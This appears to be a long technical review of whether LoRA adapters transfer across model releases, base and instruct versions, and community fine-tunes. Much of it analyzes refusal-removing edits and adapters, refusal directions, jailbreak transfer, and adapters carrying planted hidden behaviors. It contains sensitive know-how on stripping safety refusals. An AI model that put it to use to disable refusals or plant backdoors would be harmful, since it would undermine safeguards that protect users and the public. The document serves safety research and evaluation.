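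The Qwen adapter's average score on eight commonsense tests fell from 84.1% to 69.1%. Scores rose on both sets of science questions from the ARC benchmark, but the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 73.1% to 18.1%. Guessing would get about half of the BoolQ questions right, so lost ability alone can't explain so low a score. The model either chose wrong answers systematically or, more likely, often failed to give an answer that the scoring recognized. An adapter that was disrupting the model could cause that, whereas one that had merely lost its effect should have left scores closer to those of the model without an adapter.

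Chen and colleagues made the most controlled measurement on a real release, following their film-tagging adapters across the Qwen3-4B refresh. Each of the 19 users had labeled between 92 and 251 films, each with one of 15 tags. The researchers trained a personal adapter on three quarters of a user's films, tested it on the remaining quarter, and repeated this until every quarter had served as the test set.

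| Model after the refresh | Accuracy | Change from before | Previously correct answers now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old personal adapter, copied | 51.6% | −7.2 points | 23% |
| Personal adapter, retrained | 58.3% | −0.5 points | 17% |
| New general adapter, no personal training | 44.5% | −14.3 points | 37% |

Before the refresh, the personal adapters averaged 58.9%. The copied adapters' loss was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2 to 9.5 points. They still beat a general film-tagging adapter trained for the new model by 7.1 points. Retrained personal adapters beat it by 13.8 points, so the copies kept about half of the benefit of personal training.

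The 23% needs the 17% beside it. Even a properly retrained adapter changed about one in six of the answers that had been right, and some of that is the ordinary randomness of training. In other upgrades that Chen and colleagues studied, two identical training runs for the same user differed by two to three points in accuracy. The copy's excess over retraining is about six percentage points. The flips also show that the old adapter did more than fade. Out of every 100 films, the old model had tagged about 59 correctly. Roughly 13 or 14 of those became wrong after the copy, and since the net loss was only about 7, some 6 films that the old model had tagged wrongly became right. (These are approximate, because the published figures are averages over users.)

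### What could reconcile the results

| Study and update | Test | Old adapter on source model | Old adapter on target model | Retrained on target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: Mistral-7B, simulated update | BoolQ | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| Same | GSM8K | 34.0% | 41.3% | 35.0% |
| Gu and colleagues: Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B | BoolQ | 73.1% | 18.1% | 72.6% |
| Same | GSM8K | 81.0% | 40.0% | 84.9% |
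| Chen and colleagues: Qwen3-4B refresh | Film tagging | 58.9% | 51.6% | 58.3% |

The type of task clearly matters within a single update, as the math and code results for Qwen2.5 show. It can't explain the disagreement between studies, because the first two both tested BoolQ and GSM8K and got opposite results. The number of steps in a math solution, any of which can ruin the answer, doesn't fully explain the losses in math either. MATH is harder than GSM8K and has longer solutions, but scores on it fell proportionally less. The Qwen adapter dropped from 44.10% to 32.08% on MATH, and the InternLM adapter only from 28.88% to 25.34%.

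The size of the update is a better candidate explanation. Xu and colleagues trained on 48,000 text sequences per round (6,000 steps of eight), and Khan and colleagues ran four epochs over one dataset of example answers. Developers train on far more text for a new release, and usually follow it with new post-training. The larger and more varied D is, the more the activations can turn. The real releases in the table are also the ones where adapters lost performance, which is consistent with this. But nobody has tested one adapter on a series of increasingly large updates and reported how far the activations turned at each step, and Xu and colleagues' fourth round suggests that more training does not always cause a greater loss.

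The rank of the update could also matter. A rank-64 update to a matrix with 4,096 input dimensions leaves the matrix's effect on at least 4,032 of them unchanged, so a task adapter's direction may well escape most of the change. Khan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used low-rank updates in all their main experiments because their hardware could not retrain every weight. Real updates have no such limit. The old adapters also worked on the Mistral-7B that Khan and colleagues updated in full, but that test used the same data, so it shows only that a fairly small update is harmless whatever its rank.

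How much the adapter originally improved the model also matters. The two old GSM8K adapters ended at almost the same score on their new models, 41.3% and 40.0%. The first counts as a success and the second as a failure only because they started from 34% and 81%. Khan and colleagues trained their adapter on GSM8K for one epoch, while Gu and colleagues trained theirs on 100,000 examples from MetaMathQA, a large set of math problems with solutions. An adapter that raises a score by 20 or 30 points can lose fewer points than one that brings the score close to the maximum, and perhaps it depends less on the fine details of its source model.

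Gu and colleagues have direct evidence that an adapter's performance on another version of a model depends partly on how the adapter was trained, and not only on how much the two versions differ. They trained a second adapter on Qwen2-7B while randomly switching off parts of the model's feed-forward layers, so that the adapter could not rely on any particular part of them. This adapter scored 84.61% on GSM8K when moved unchanged to Qwen2.5-7B, while the ordinary one scored 40.03%. The task, source model and target model were the same for both adapters.

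Their explanation is that further pretraining changes feed-forward layers more than attention layers. They compared Qwen2 with Qwen2.5, and InternLM2 with InternLM2.5, after fine-tuning each model on math. Within each pair, activation patterns were similar in the attention layers but different in the feed-forward layers. The evidence is limited to plots of selected dimensions from two model families, and it doesn't include a measure of how far any direction rotated. If the explanation is right, an adapter that modifies only attention matrices should carry over better than one that also modifies feed-forward matrices, but the published comparisons don't test this.

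The scoring method can exaggerate or hide a loss in performance. Chen and colleagues took whichever of the 15 tags the model rated most likely, so every film received a valid tag and damage to the adapter could appear only as wrong tags. A test that scores the model's written answer also penalizes answers in the wrong form, so it may show a collapse, as BoolQ did, where comparing probabilities would have shown a modest decline.

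## Moving an adapter between base and instruct models

A base model and its instruct counterpart normally have the same layers, widths and module names, so an adapter made for one loads on the other. The difference D between their weights contains all the changes made in post-training, including those that taught the instruct model to refuse. An adapter trained to remove refusals from the instruct model counteracts behavior that the base model mostly lacks. An adapter trained on the base model and moved to the instruct model has to counteract refusal training that the base model had not received.

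An adapter moved between base and instruct models can subtract too much or too little along the refusal direction. Suppose that on a harmful prompt one layer of the base model writes 1 unit along this direction, and post-training raises that to 8 in the instruct model. An adapter that cancels this component in the instruct model subtracts 8. Its correction depends on the layer's input and not on the target model's weights, so if the input is similar, it also subtracts 8 from the base model's 1, leaving −7. An adapter that cancels the component in the base model subtracts only 1, leaving 7 of the instruct model's 8 units.

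Most of the evidence on refusals comes from researchers who took a refusal direction from one model and erased it in another, without using an adapter. Erasing calculates how much to remove for each input, so it would leave 0 in both halves of the example. These experiments are therefore an easier test of transfer than reusing an adapter directly. If erasing the old direction fails on the target, an adapter that relies on that direction alone will probably fail too, but if erasing succeeds, that is weaker evidence that the adapter will work.

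### From instruct to base

Base models do refuse some harmful requests, so Arditi and colleagues' statement that they do not is too strong. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and counted the answers that opened with a stock refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Other tests found much less refusal in base models. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, measured 21% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 98% for the instruct version. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found little refusal in the base checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B, whose developer has also released checkpoints from several stages of post-training.

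The refusal rate also depends heavily on how the prompt introduces the speaker. In a further check, reported in the comments on the post by Kissane and colleagues, the base model Pythia 12B had a refusal rate of 13% when the prompt only labeled the user and the assistant. The rate rose to 100% with a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, although many of these refusals claimed inability instead of objecting to the request. A base model continues text, and an assistant declining a harmful request is a plausible continuation. One commenter expected the same model to refuse less often if the label were "henchman". A transfer test that changes the prompt wording between the runs with and without the adapter could therefore produce almost any result.

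Base models also have quite different training histories. Commenters pointed out that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction examples and text generated by earlier Qwen models, and that Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. LLaMA 1 7B has a simpler history because Meta collected its data before ChatGPT's release, yet it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt or stated that it did not understand, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations.

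Some base models rarely refuse, so a 2% refusal rate after moving an adapter from the instruct model to the base model doesn't show that the adapter worked unless we also know the base model's rate without it. Even a drop from 21% to 2% is hard to interpret, because a base model may follow a question with another question, which a search for refusal phrases counts as a non-refusal.

Some evidence suggests that the instruct model's refusal direction can work in a base model. Kissane and colleagues found that erasing the direction removed nearly all refusals in the base versions of Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B. Adding it made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests and many harmless ones. In LLaMA 1 7B, however, adding a refusal direction produced refusals, but erasing it did not remove them. An adapter that acts on this direction could therefore reduce refusals in two of the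 three base models. The researchers tested only these three and warn that small edits to the prompt can change a base model's answers considerably.

An adapter that subtracts more of the refusal direction than a model contains could damage the model. Arditi and colleagues compared erasing the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct with subtracting a fixed amount of it. Both changes cut the refusal rate from 95% to 1%. They also measured how well each altered model predicted the original's answers to harmless requests, using a loss score where lower is better. Erasing raised the loss from 0.195 to 0.213, and subtracting raised it to 0.441. Activations on harmless prompts contain little of the refusal direction, so subtracting a fixed amount pushes them outside their usual range. If post-training supplied most of what the adapter learned to cancel, a base model may contain little of it on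 any prompt. The adapter could then make the base model worse at ordinary text while having few refusals to remove.

### Present in the base model without controlling it

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues tested whether safety training creates the refusal direction or whether base models already have it. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through four chat models and their base models, and compared the activations with each chat model's refusal direction. The results were nearly the same in the base and chat models, with high similarity on harmful instructions and low similarity on harmless ones. They took this as a sign that safety training repurposes an existing representation. They did not erase or add the direction in the base models, so the experiment shows that the direction distinguishes harmful from harmless instructions there, but not that it affects what the model writes.

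A base model and its instruct version can represent harmfulness along the same direction but respond differently, because later layers have to turn that information into a refusal. For example, a harmful prompt might measure 8 along the direction and a harmless one 1, in both models. In the base model, each unit adds 0.1 to the score of an opening such as "I cannot", so the harmful prompt contributes 0.8. A competing continuation, perhaps another question, scores 3, so the model produces that instead. Post-training raises the contribution to 1 per unit, which gives the refusal a score of 8 and makes it the output. Comparing activations along the direction would show no difference between the two models, even though only the instruct model refuses.

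Erasing the direction lowers the instruct model's refusal score from 8 to 0 and stops the refusal. In the base model, the score falls from 0.8 to 0, but the output doesn't visibly change because the model already favored the other continuation. Labunets saw this pattern in OLMo-2 1B, where erasing the direction estimated from the base checkpoint barely changed that checkpoint's refusal rate. A working direction was present by the next released checkpoint, after supervised fine-tuning. The base result is weak evidence that the direction is absent or inactive, because the base model refused so few of the 60 test prompts that even perfect erasure could barely lower the rate.

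Post-training can therefore change how much a model writes along the direction, as in the opening example, or how strongly later layers respond to it. An instruct-trained adapter overshoots on the base model only if the amount written changed. If the response changed instead, the adapter subtracts about the right amount and has no visible effect.

Labunets also estimated how a training step on the opening token of a refusal would shift activations in the instruct version of OLMo-2 1B. Steps toward refusals moved activations one way along the refusal direction, and steps toward compliant answers moved them the other way. The main axis of the shifts had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, a moderate match. Because the model had already finished post-training, this result cannot establish whether its base version had a usable refusal direction. It does suggest that refusal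 training strengthens the direction in a way that an adapter made for the base model could not have taken into account.

### From base to instruct

Du and colleagues tested this by taking a refusal direction from each base model and erasing it in the corresponding instruct model. For comparison, they also erased the instruct model's own direction. The table gives the share of 100 harmful prompts that the instruct model refused, counting an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock refusal phrase.

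| Instruct model | Unmodified | Own direction erased | Base model's direction erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% |

The paper states that neither the Gemma nor the Qwen base direction can successfully change the instruct model's behavior, but in these results the Qwen direction removed most refusals. The statement fits the reverse experiment better, where adding the base direction made Qwen's chat model refuse 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 68% for its own direction. The figures for Gemma were 9% and 75%. The introduction also states that refusal directions transfer from post-trained models to base models. None of the paper's tables test this, and the support for it comes from earlier work by Kissane and colleagues.

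Refusal directions from base models are thus unreliable in instruct models, though they sometimes work. Qwen-1.5-0.5B may be the exception because its base version already refuses much as its chat version does. It is also by far the smallest of the three models, and three are too few to tell whether its size or its base version's refusals explain the result. LLaMA 1 7B fits the more common pattern, since Kissane and colleagues could remove Vicuna's refusals with Vicuna's own direction but not with the base model's.

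The failures are specific to refusal. Du and colleagues also tested a truthfulness direction, which separates true statements from false ones. They used the base model's direction to flip Llama-3.1-8B Instruct's true-or-false answers about cities, and the effect was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is a complete flip. The instruct model's own direction scored 0.88, so post-training evidently left the truthfulness direction almost unchanged. Some ordinary skills may therefore carry over from base to instruct better than anything that involves refusals.

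One reason for the failures may be that the base model's direction works poorly even on the base model itself. Llama-3.1-8B's base version refused 21% of harmful prompts, and erasing its own direction lowered that only to 17%. Because the base model refuses so few harmful prompts, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts probably reflects topic and wording as much as refusal.

This explanation works less well for Gemma-2-9B, where transfer succeeded only from the instruct model to the base model. Kissane and colleagues reported that erasing the instruct model's refusal direction removed the base model's refusals, while erasing the base model's refusal direction left the instruct model with an 87% refusal rate. The two groups used different prompts, which may account for part of the gap. But one should also expect a one-way result if refusal outweighs compliance by a wide margin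 in the instruct model and a narrow one in the base model.

If two directions differ by an angle θ, erasing one removes a share cos²θ of the component along the other. In the instruct model above, a refusal scores 8 and its competitor 3, so erasing has to remove more than 62.5% of the refusal score, and the directions must lie within about 38 degrees of each other. In a base model where a refusal scores 3.5 and its competitor 3, removing 15% is enough, and the directions can be up to about 67 degrees apart. At any angle between 38 and 67 degrees, an adapter would work when moved to the base model but fail when moved to the instruct model. The threshold would also explain why the refusal rates in the table are mostly near one extreme or the other.

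Du and colleagues also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B from the Tülu project that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless prompts, but erasing that direction left it refusing 99% of harmful ones. Adding a direction can therefore trigger refusals even when the model's own refusals don't depend on it. The Tülu model and Meta's instruct model were trained separately from the same base, although the paper calls the Tülu model an intermediate stage. Erasing the Tülu model's direction in Meta's instruct model cut refusals from 98% to 36%, so these two models shared more of their refusal mechanism than Meta's instruct model shared with the base.

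When adapters have been moved unchanged to another model, planted behaviors have carried over less well than useful skills. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained math and coding adapters on Llama-2-7B and planted hidden behaviors in them. One made the model mention Amazon in answers to questions about OpenAI, and another made its answers about Joe Biden negative. The researchers then added the adapters unchanged to Llama-2-chat.

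| Adapter and effect | On Llama-2 | On Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Math: answers with the planted mention | 92.5% | 60% |
| Code: answers with the planted mention | 85% | 15% |
| Math: fall in positivity score (0 to 100) | 44 points | 21 points |
| Code: fall in positivity score (0 to 100) | 43 points | 14 points |
| Math: gain on a math test, nothing planted | 2.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Code: gain on a coding test, nothing planted | 2.4 points | −1.4 points |

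Every planted behavior weakened after the move, by an amount that depended on the adapter. The code adapter also lost its useful skill, which suggests that it fit the chat model badly overall. The math adapter kept most of its small gain on the math test but lost about a third of one planted behavior and half of the other. An adapter's performance on its advertised task is therefore a poor guide to whether its other effects survive a move. The skill gains are small, though, and come without error margins. The planted-mention rates are all multiples of 2.5%, consistent with about 40 test questions, so each could easily be off by 10 or 15 points. Errors of that size are still too small to explain the difference between 60% and 15%.

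The planted behaviors may have been fragile because of where the adapter stored them. On Llama-2 itself, removing the math adapter's feed-forward corrections cut the planted mention from 92.5% to 35% and left the math score intact. Gu and colleagues argued that further pretraining changes feed-forward layers more than attention layers. If post-training does the same, it would disturb the planted behavior more than the math skill. Liu and colleagues did not check this on the chat model.

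A refusal-removing adapter from the base model might carry over better or worse than these numbers suggest. Llama-2-chat's post-training did not target mentions of Amazon, so the planted behavior weakened as a side effect. A refusal-removing adapter would face the same side effects and also training aimed directly against it. On the other hand, producing a particular word on cue may require the adapter to fit the model more precisely than disrupting refusals, which even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken. Liu and colleagues did not report how often Llama-2-chat refused harmful requests with their adapters attached, so their experiment does not show which consideration matters more.

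## Refusal-removing adapters on later releases and community fine-tunes

The direct evidence on later releases comes from a few model cards, the description pages for models on Hugging Face. In 2024, the Hugging Face user grimjim applied an adapter made from Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote that the result "appears to work", and inferred that the two models share many internal features. Another user, mlabonne, repeated this with the 70-billion-parameter models and reported that the result was fully uncensored in personal tests but that its effect on benchmarks needed more rigorous evaluation. mlabonne also reported success on Hermes 3 70B, a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 from Nous Research. That card includes one example question, which the unedited Hermes 3 refused and the edited version answered.

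None of the cards gives a refusal rate or names a judge, so "works" could mean anything from fewer apologies to detailed harmful answers. They also lack controls. A proper test would run the same prompts on the unedited target model, on the source model with the adapter, and on the target with a random change of the same size, because damage alone can stop a model from refusing. The cards don't report capability tests either, although mlabonne says the 70B model kept its high quality.

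The missing baseline matters least for Llama 3.1. Du and colleagues found that the unedited 8B instruct model refused 98% of harmful prompts, so answering most of them with the adapter applied would be a real change. The baseline matters more for Hermes 3, because the card doesn't give that model's refusal rate.

Another weakness of the Hermes 3 example is that mlabonne describes the question as legitimate, so the adapter may have removed a needless refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 between the directions for refusing harmful and harmless requests, which makes them nearly unrelated. An adapter could therefore suppress one kind of refusal and leave most of the other.

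Still, an adapter should have almost no effect on an unrelated model, so if grimjim and mlabonne were right about what they saw, Meta probably trained Llama 3.1 starting from weights it had used for Llama 3. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of a refusal-removing adapter moved between releases. The closest experiments moved adapters and directions that strengthen refusals.

### What an old edit leaves behind

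Some refusal-removing adapters store an edit that stops a weight matrix W from writing anything along the refusal direction. Algebra shows how much of the output along that direction remains when someone reuses such an adapter on a newer model. Let u be the refusal direction, written as a unit-length column vector, and let uᵀ be the same vector written as a row. For an input x, the matrix outputs Wx, and the amount of that output along u is uᵀWx. Removing it changes the matrix from W to W − uuᵀW.

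The adapter stores only the change, which its maker computed from the source model's weights, W_old. That change is −uuᵀW_old. Adding it to the target model's weights, W_new, gives W_new − uuᵀW_old, and the part of this matrix that still writes along u is

uuᵀ(W_new − W_old)

An edit computed for the target itself would leave nothing along u. The bracket is the difference D between the two models, so the old adapter leaves something along u only where further training changed what this matrix writes in that direction.

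Here is an example with two inputs and two outputs:

u = (1, 0)

W_old = [[2, 1], [0, 1]]

W_new = [[2.2, 0.9], [0.1, 1]]

Since u is (1, 0), only a matrix's first row affects how much it writes along u. The stored change is [[−2, −1], [0, 0]], and adding it to W_new gives [[0.2, −0.1], [0.1, 1]]. This shrinks the length of the first row from √(2.2² + 0.9²), or about 2.38, to √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.22, which is about 9% of its original length. The second row is unchanged.

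The share that remains varies with the input. For the input (1, 1), the new matrix writes 3.1 along u and the adapter subtracts 3, which leaves 3%. For (1, −1), the matrix writes 1.3 and the adapter subtracts 1, which leaves 23%. For (0, 1), the adapter subtracts slightly too much and leaves −0.1. An old adapter could therefore suppress refusals on most harmful prompts but fail on some, even if the average leftover is small.

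If a small part of the refusal score remains, the model may still not refuse. In the instruct model discussed earlier, a refusal scored 8 and its closest competitor 3. If 9% of the refusal score survives, it falls to about 0.7, well below the competitor's 3. Further training would have to change the amount written along u by more than about 37% before the model refused again. Many point releases may change it by less than that, which would explain the reports on Llama 3.1 even if the two models are not very similar.

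An edit of this form also has an advantage over ordinary adapters, which lose effect when earlier layers change their inputs. The old adapter receives the same changed input as the new matrix and subtracts what the old matrix would have written along u for that input, so only the difference between the two matrices' outputs along u remains.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, measured something very close to this difference by comparing Llama-2-7b-chat with a public fine-tune of it for medical text. On harmful prompts, one layer of the fine-tune wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction than the same layer of the chat model. They also ran the chat model's version of the layer on the fine-tune's inputs and found that almost all of the shortfall came from changes in earlier layers,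 not from the layer's own weights. The average leftover in that layer would therefore be a small part of that quarter, and an old edit should fit the fine-tune nearly as well as it fit the chat model. The result covers one layer of one fine-tune and averages over prompts, and a point release probably changes the weights more.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to an adapter trained on example answers. Such an adapter can remove refusals in many ways, and its matrices needn't track what the old model wrote along any one direction. Changed inputs can affect it just as they can affect a math or film-tagging adapter. The cards on Llama 3.1 describe adapters made from an edited model, so their success is weaker evidence about trained adapters.

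### If the refusal direction has turned

The calculation above assumes that the new model uses the same refusal direction. If training has rotated that direction, the adapter still removes the old u, and the leftover depends on the angle as well as on D. The next table uses the same two matrices and assumes the direction has rotated toward the second output. The last column gives the share of W_new's output along the new direction that remains after applying the old adapter.

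| Cosine between old and new directions | Angle | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0° | 9% |
| 0.98 | 11° | 10% |
| 0.71 | 45° | 32% |
| 0.18 | 80° | 78% |

A small rotation of the refusal direction adds almost nothing to what the adapter leaves behind, while a rotation of 80 degrees makes most of the edit ineffective. The exact shares apply only to this example, but its cosines are the ends of the ranges that Han and Takahashi (2026) reported in *Safety Direction Adapter*, where they compared the refusal directions of public fine-tunes with those of the instruct models they came from. The cosines ran from 0.71 to 0.98 for fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.18 to 1.00 for the Llama-3.2-1B family. Han and Takahashi count the pretrained base model among the Llama fine-tunes, and it may account for the lowest figure.

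Some of the variation is measurement error. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* estimated one model's refusal direction 100 times from small random samples of prompts. The estimates had an average cosine of 0.96 with a reference direction, with a minimum of 0.90. A cosine of 0.98 between a fine-tune and its parent would therefore be expected even if the direction had not moved, but 0.71 means that it has. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) also found that the direction drifts during instruction fine-tuning. They name this drift as one cause of lost safety, and limiting it during training reduced the loss of safety.

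Further post-training by the same developer seems to change the refusal direction less. Labunets compared four released checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B: one after supervised fine-tuning, one after preference training, one after a stage of reinforcement learning, and the final instruct model. All four refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts, and the earlier checkpoints' refusal directions were closely aligned with the final model's throughout the network. Supervised fine-tuning apparently set the direction, and the later stages kept it. If a point release differs from the previous one mainly in its later post-training, an old adapter would therefore start out well matched to the new model's refusal direction.

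Although the directions pointed nearly the same way, erasing the checkpoint's own direction removed substantially fewer refusals after supervised fine-tuning than at the three later stages. The supervised checkpoint may have relied partly on other signals, or a weaker signal may have been enough to make it refuse. Labunets did not apply one checkpoint's direction to another, so the experiment doesn't show how an adapter would perform on a different checkpoint. The stages also come from one post-training run on one base model, while two releases can differ in their pretraining and safety data.

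A fine-tune can also keep its parent's refusal direction without refusing as its parent did. Han and Takahashi found only a weak association between the cosine and how much a model's overall results fell in their tests. Two Qwen fine-tunes, one for programming and one for screening other models' conversations, had cosines near 1, but their results still fell a lot. In the medical model studied by Chhabra and colleagues, the parent's direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts, though less sharply, and the fine-tune produced less activation along it. Cosines can help an evaluator guess whether an old adapter will match a fine-tune, but they can't replace counting refusals.

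### Models from separate pretraining runs

A developer may pretrain a new model from scratch and still call it the next version of an old one. The two models may have similar architectures, data and refusal policies, but their weights have no common starting point.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how much a shared pretraining run matters for refusals. They gave the same safety training to 1-billion-parameter base models and recorded which jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) succeeded on each. Success rates across prompts correlated at 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between two pretrained separately on the same data, and 0.779 between two pretrained separately on different data. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the most effective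 on another in 67% of cases when both came from the same run, and in 27% when they came from separate runs.

Chang and colleagues did not measure refusal directions or move adapters between models. Their result most likely understates how much a separate pretraining run would weaken an adapter. A jailbreak is text that can be given to any model, and two unrelated models may respond to it similarly because they were trained on similar data, but an adapter depends on internal directions that separate runs don't share.

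Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with the same recipe and random seed, but on their own hardware and software. The new models agreed with the original barely more than models trained from a different seed did. For an adapter, then, two models are related if one was trained from a copy of the other's weights or if both were trained from copies of the same weights.

The figure of 0.984 would probably be lower for real point releases. The sibling models in that comparison differed only in the order of their post-training examples, whereas developers usually change the examples too when they issue a new version. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data in a further experiment and again found a wide gap between shared and separate pretraining runs. But they compared models that had the same safety data as each other, so the experiment doesn't show how far a change of safety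 data alone would separate two siblings.

Direct reuse is even less likely to work between different architectures. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a refusal direction taken unchanged from a model with another architecture had a cosine similarity of 0.01 with the target model's own refusal direction. Erasing the borrowed direction would remove about one ten-thousandth of the target's refusal signal.

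Similar refusal behavior is weak evidence that two models share weights. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open models, found that tendencies to refuse or comply are stable within a model family across generations and sizes, as one would expect if a developer kept the same policy on what its models should decline. Llama 2 and Llama 3 could refuse the same requests in the same tone without sharing any weights that would let an adapter trained on one work on the other.

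The developer of a new release knows whether it continues from old weights, though outsiders often can't tell. If it does, the developer should assume that old adapters have a fair chance of working and test them. If it doesn't, direct reuse is very unlikely to work, but the test takes little effort and is still worth running. The Llama 3.1 reports also shouldn't be extended to other model families without a test. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared fresh refusal removal on older and newer models and found that conclusions from one pair of releases did not hold for another.

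### Adapters that put refusals back

Han and Takahashi ran the closest thing to a controlled transfer test, but with adapters that strengthen refusals instead of removing them. They wanted to help companies that use public fine-tunes whose refusals have weakened. They built one small adapter from each instruct model and attached it unchanged to that model's fine-tunes. The adapter stores a scaled-down copy of uuᵀW_old, computed from the instruct model, so it has the same form as the edit analyzed above but adds to the refusal signal.

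Unlike the model cards, the evaluation scores each fine-tune with and without the adapter, using the majority verdict of three judge models. It gives separate scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better, for harmful requests, misuse in cybersecurity, needless refusals and general ability. None of the test prompts were used to build the adapter, but both sets of prompts came from the same benchmarks, so the results may not hold for very different requests.

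On average, the eight Llama-3.2-1B models had lost 4.9 points of safety compared with the instruct model, and the adapter added about 8.5. This left them somewhat safer than their parent, with little change in needless refusals or general ability. The four Qwen3-1.7B fine-tunes had lost no safety on average, and the adapter made them safer than their parent too, but with a larger rise in needless refusals or a larger loss of general ability. An adapter made once thus had a useful average effect on varied models it was not made for.

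Chhabra and colleagues also used the parent model's refusal direction to strengthen refusals in fine-tunes. They tested the medical fine-tune of Llama-2-7b-chat with an automated attack that appends optimized text to a harmful request to get an answer. Adding the parent's direction cut the attack's success rate from 31% to 4%. Adding the direction estimated from the fine-tune itself, in the same place, cut it only to 25%.

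The benefit varied between models. Chhabra and colleagues refined the method to act mostly on harmful prompts and tried it on five fine-tunes. It cut the success rate of harmful finance requests from about 72% to 7% in a finance fine-tune of Gemma-2-9b-it, but only from 8.5% to 7.1% in one of Llama-2-7b-chat, where two of the other attacks worked exactly as often as before. Because they tuned the method to each fine-tune, their results show that the parent's direction remains usable but don't show whether a fixed adapter would carry over.

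These results show that fine-tunes usually keep enough of their parent's refusal mechanism for outside changes to reach it, and Han and Takahashi warn that publishing such direction adapters carries a risk of misuse. But strengthening refusals is an easier test than removing them. An adapter that strengthens refusals only has to add enough of the refusal signal, and scaling it up can hide a poor match with the new model. An adapter that removes refusals has to cancel most of the refusal signal the new model produces. In the Tülu model, for instance, the base model's direction could trigger refusals but not remove them. Success at adding refusals is therefore only moderate evidence that an old refusal-removing adapter would work on the same fine-tune.

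### Fine-tunes that already refuse less

A community fine-tune may have few refusals left to remove. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for eight professional fields, such as medicine and law, on seven models. On average, 69.8% of harmful prompts succeeded with an ordinary adapter attached, compared with 1.4% with an adapter trained on the same field plus safety examples.

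Those two figures do not show that the adapters removed refusals, because Arazzi and colleagues built on pretrained base models, which they treat as having no refusals to lose. The comparison shows that a fine-tune made from a base model refuses about as much as its own training taught it to. For domain adapters on instruct models, the paper gives an average success rate of 54.1%. Instruct models normally refuse most plain harmful requests, so a rate that high suggests a real loss of refusals, although comparisons with other studies are rough because the judges and prompts differ.

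Even on a single model, the measured success rate depended on the judge. For Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary domain adapters, it was 90% when measured by a search for refusal phrases, but 67% and 61% when measured by two classifiers that detect harmful content. Many answers evidently contained neither a refusal nor anything the classifiers labeled harmful. Because a refusal-removing adapter could hardly improve on 90%, the phrase search alone could not show whether the adapter transferred.

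Fine-tunes that inherited refusals from an instruct model have lost them to varying degrees. The table lists six of the fine-tunes that Han and Takahashi scored before attaching any adapter. Each figure is the change in score, in points, from the instruct parent, and negative means worse.

| Fine-tune | Harmful requests | Needless refusals | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
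| Llama, code-instruct | −3.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Llama, refusals deliberately removed | −1.9 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Llama, Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Qwen, Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Qwen, function calling | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

The model modified to remove refusals lost less safety than two models fine-tuned for other purposes. The removal may have been incomplete, or the 1-billion-parameter parent may already have been easy to prompt into harmful answers. Either way, an evaluator can't infer from a model's label how much it refuses. The function-calling model, by contrast, made many more needless refusals than its parent.

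An adapter's effect on a fine-tune should be measured against the unedited fine-tune, with the same prompts, system prompt and judge. Comparing the edited fine-tune with the original instruct model can make the adapter look stronger or weaker than it is. Suppose the instruct model refuses 95% of harmful prompts, a legal fine-tune of it refuses 40%, and the fine-tune with an old adapter refuses 5%. Compared with the instruct model, the adapter seems to have cut refusals by 90 percentage points, but it cut them by only 35 because the fine-tuning had already removed the other 55. If a fine-tune refuses more than its parent, the same comparison would make a working adapter look weak.

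An adapter's effect on capability should also be measured against the fine-tune without the adapter. Before Han and Takahashi attached any adapters, the fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B had already lost an average of 9.5 points of general ability, and those of Qwen3-1.7B had lost 9.2. An evaluator who used the instruct model for comparison would attribute that loss to the adapter.

The baseline also depends on which harmful prompts it includes. The three fine-tunes of Llama-2-7b-chat that Chhabra and colleagues tested answered none of 100 plain harmful requests. When the requests concerned a model's own field, the medical fine-tune answered 29%, the legal one 17% and the finance one 8%. The Gemma finance model answered 21% of the plain requests and 72% of the finance ones. Testing the Llama fine-tunes only on general prompts would miss the harmful requests they already answered in their own fields,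 and so overstate how much refusal an old adapter still had to remove there.

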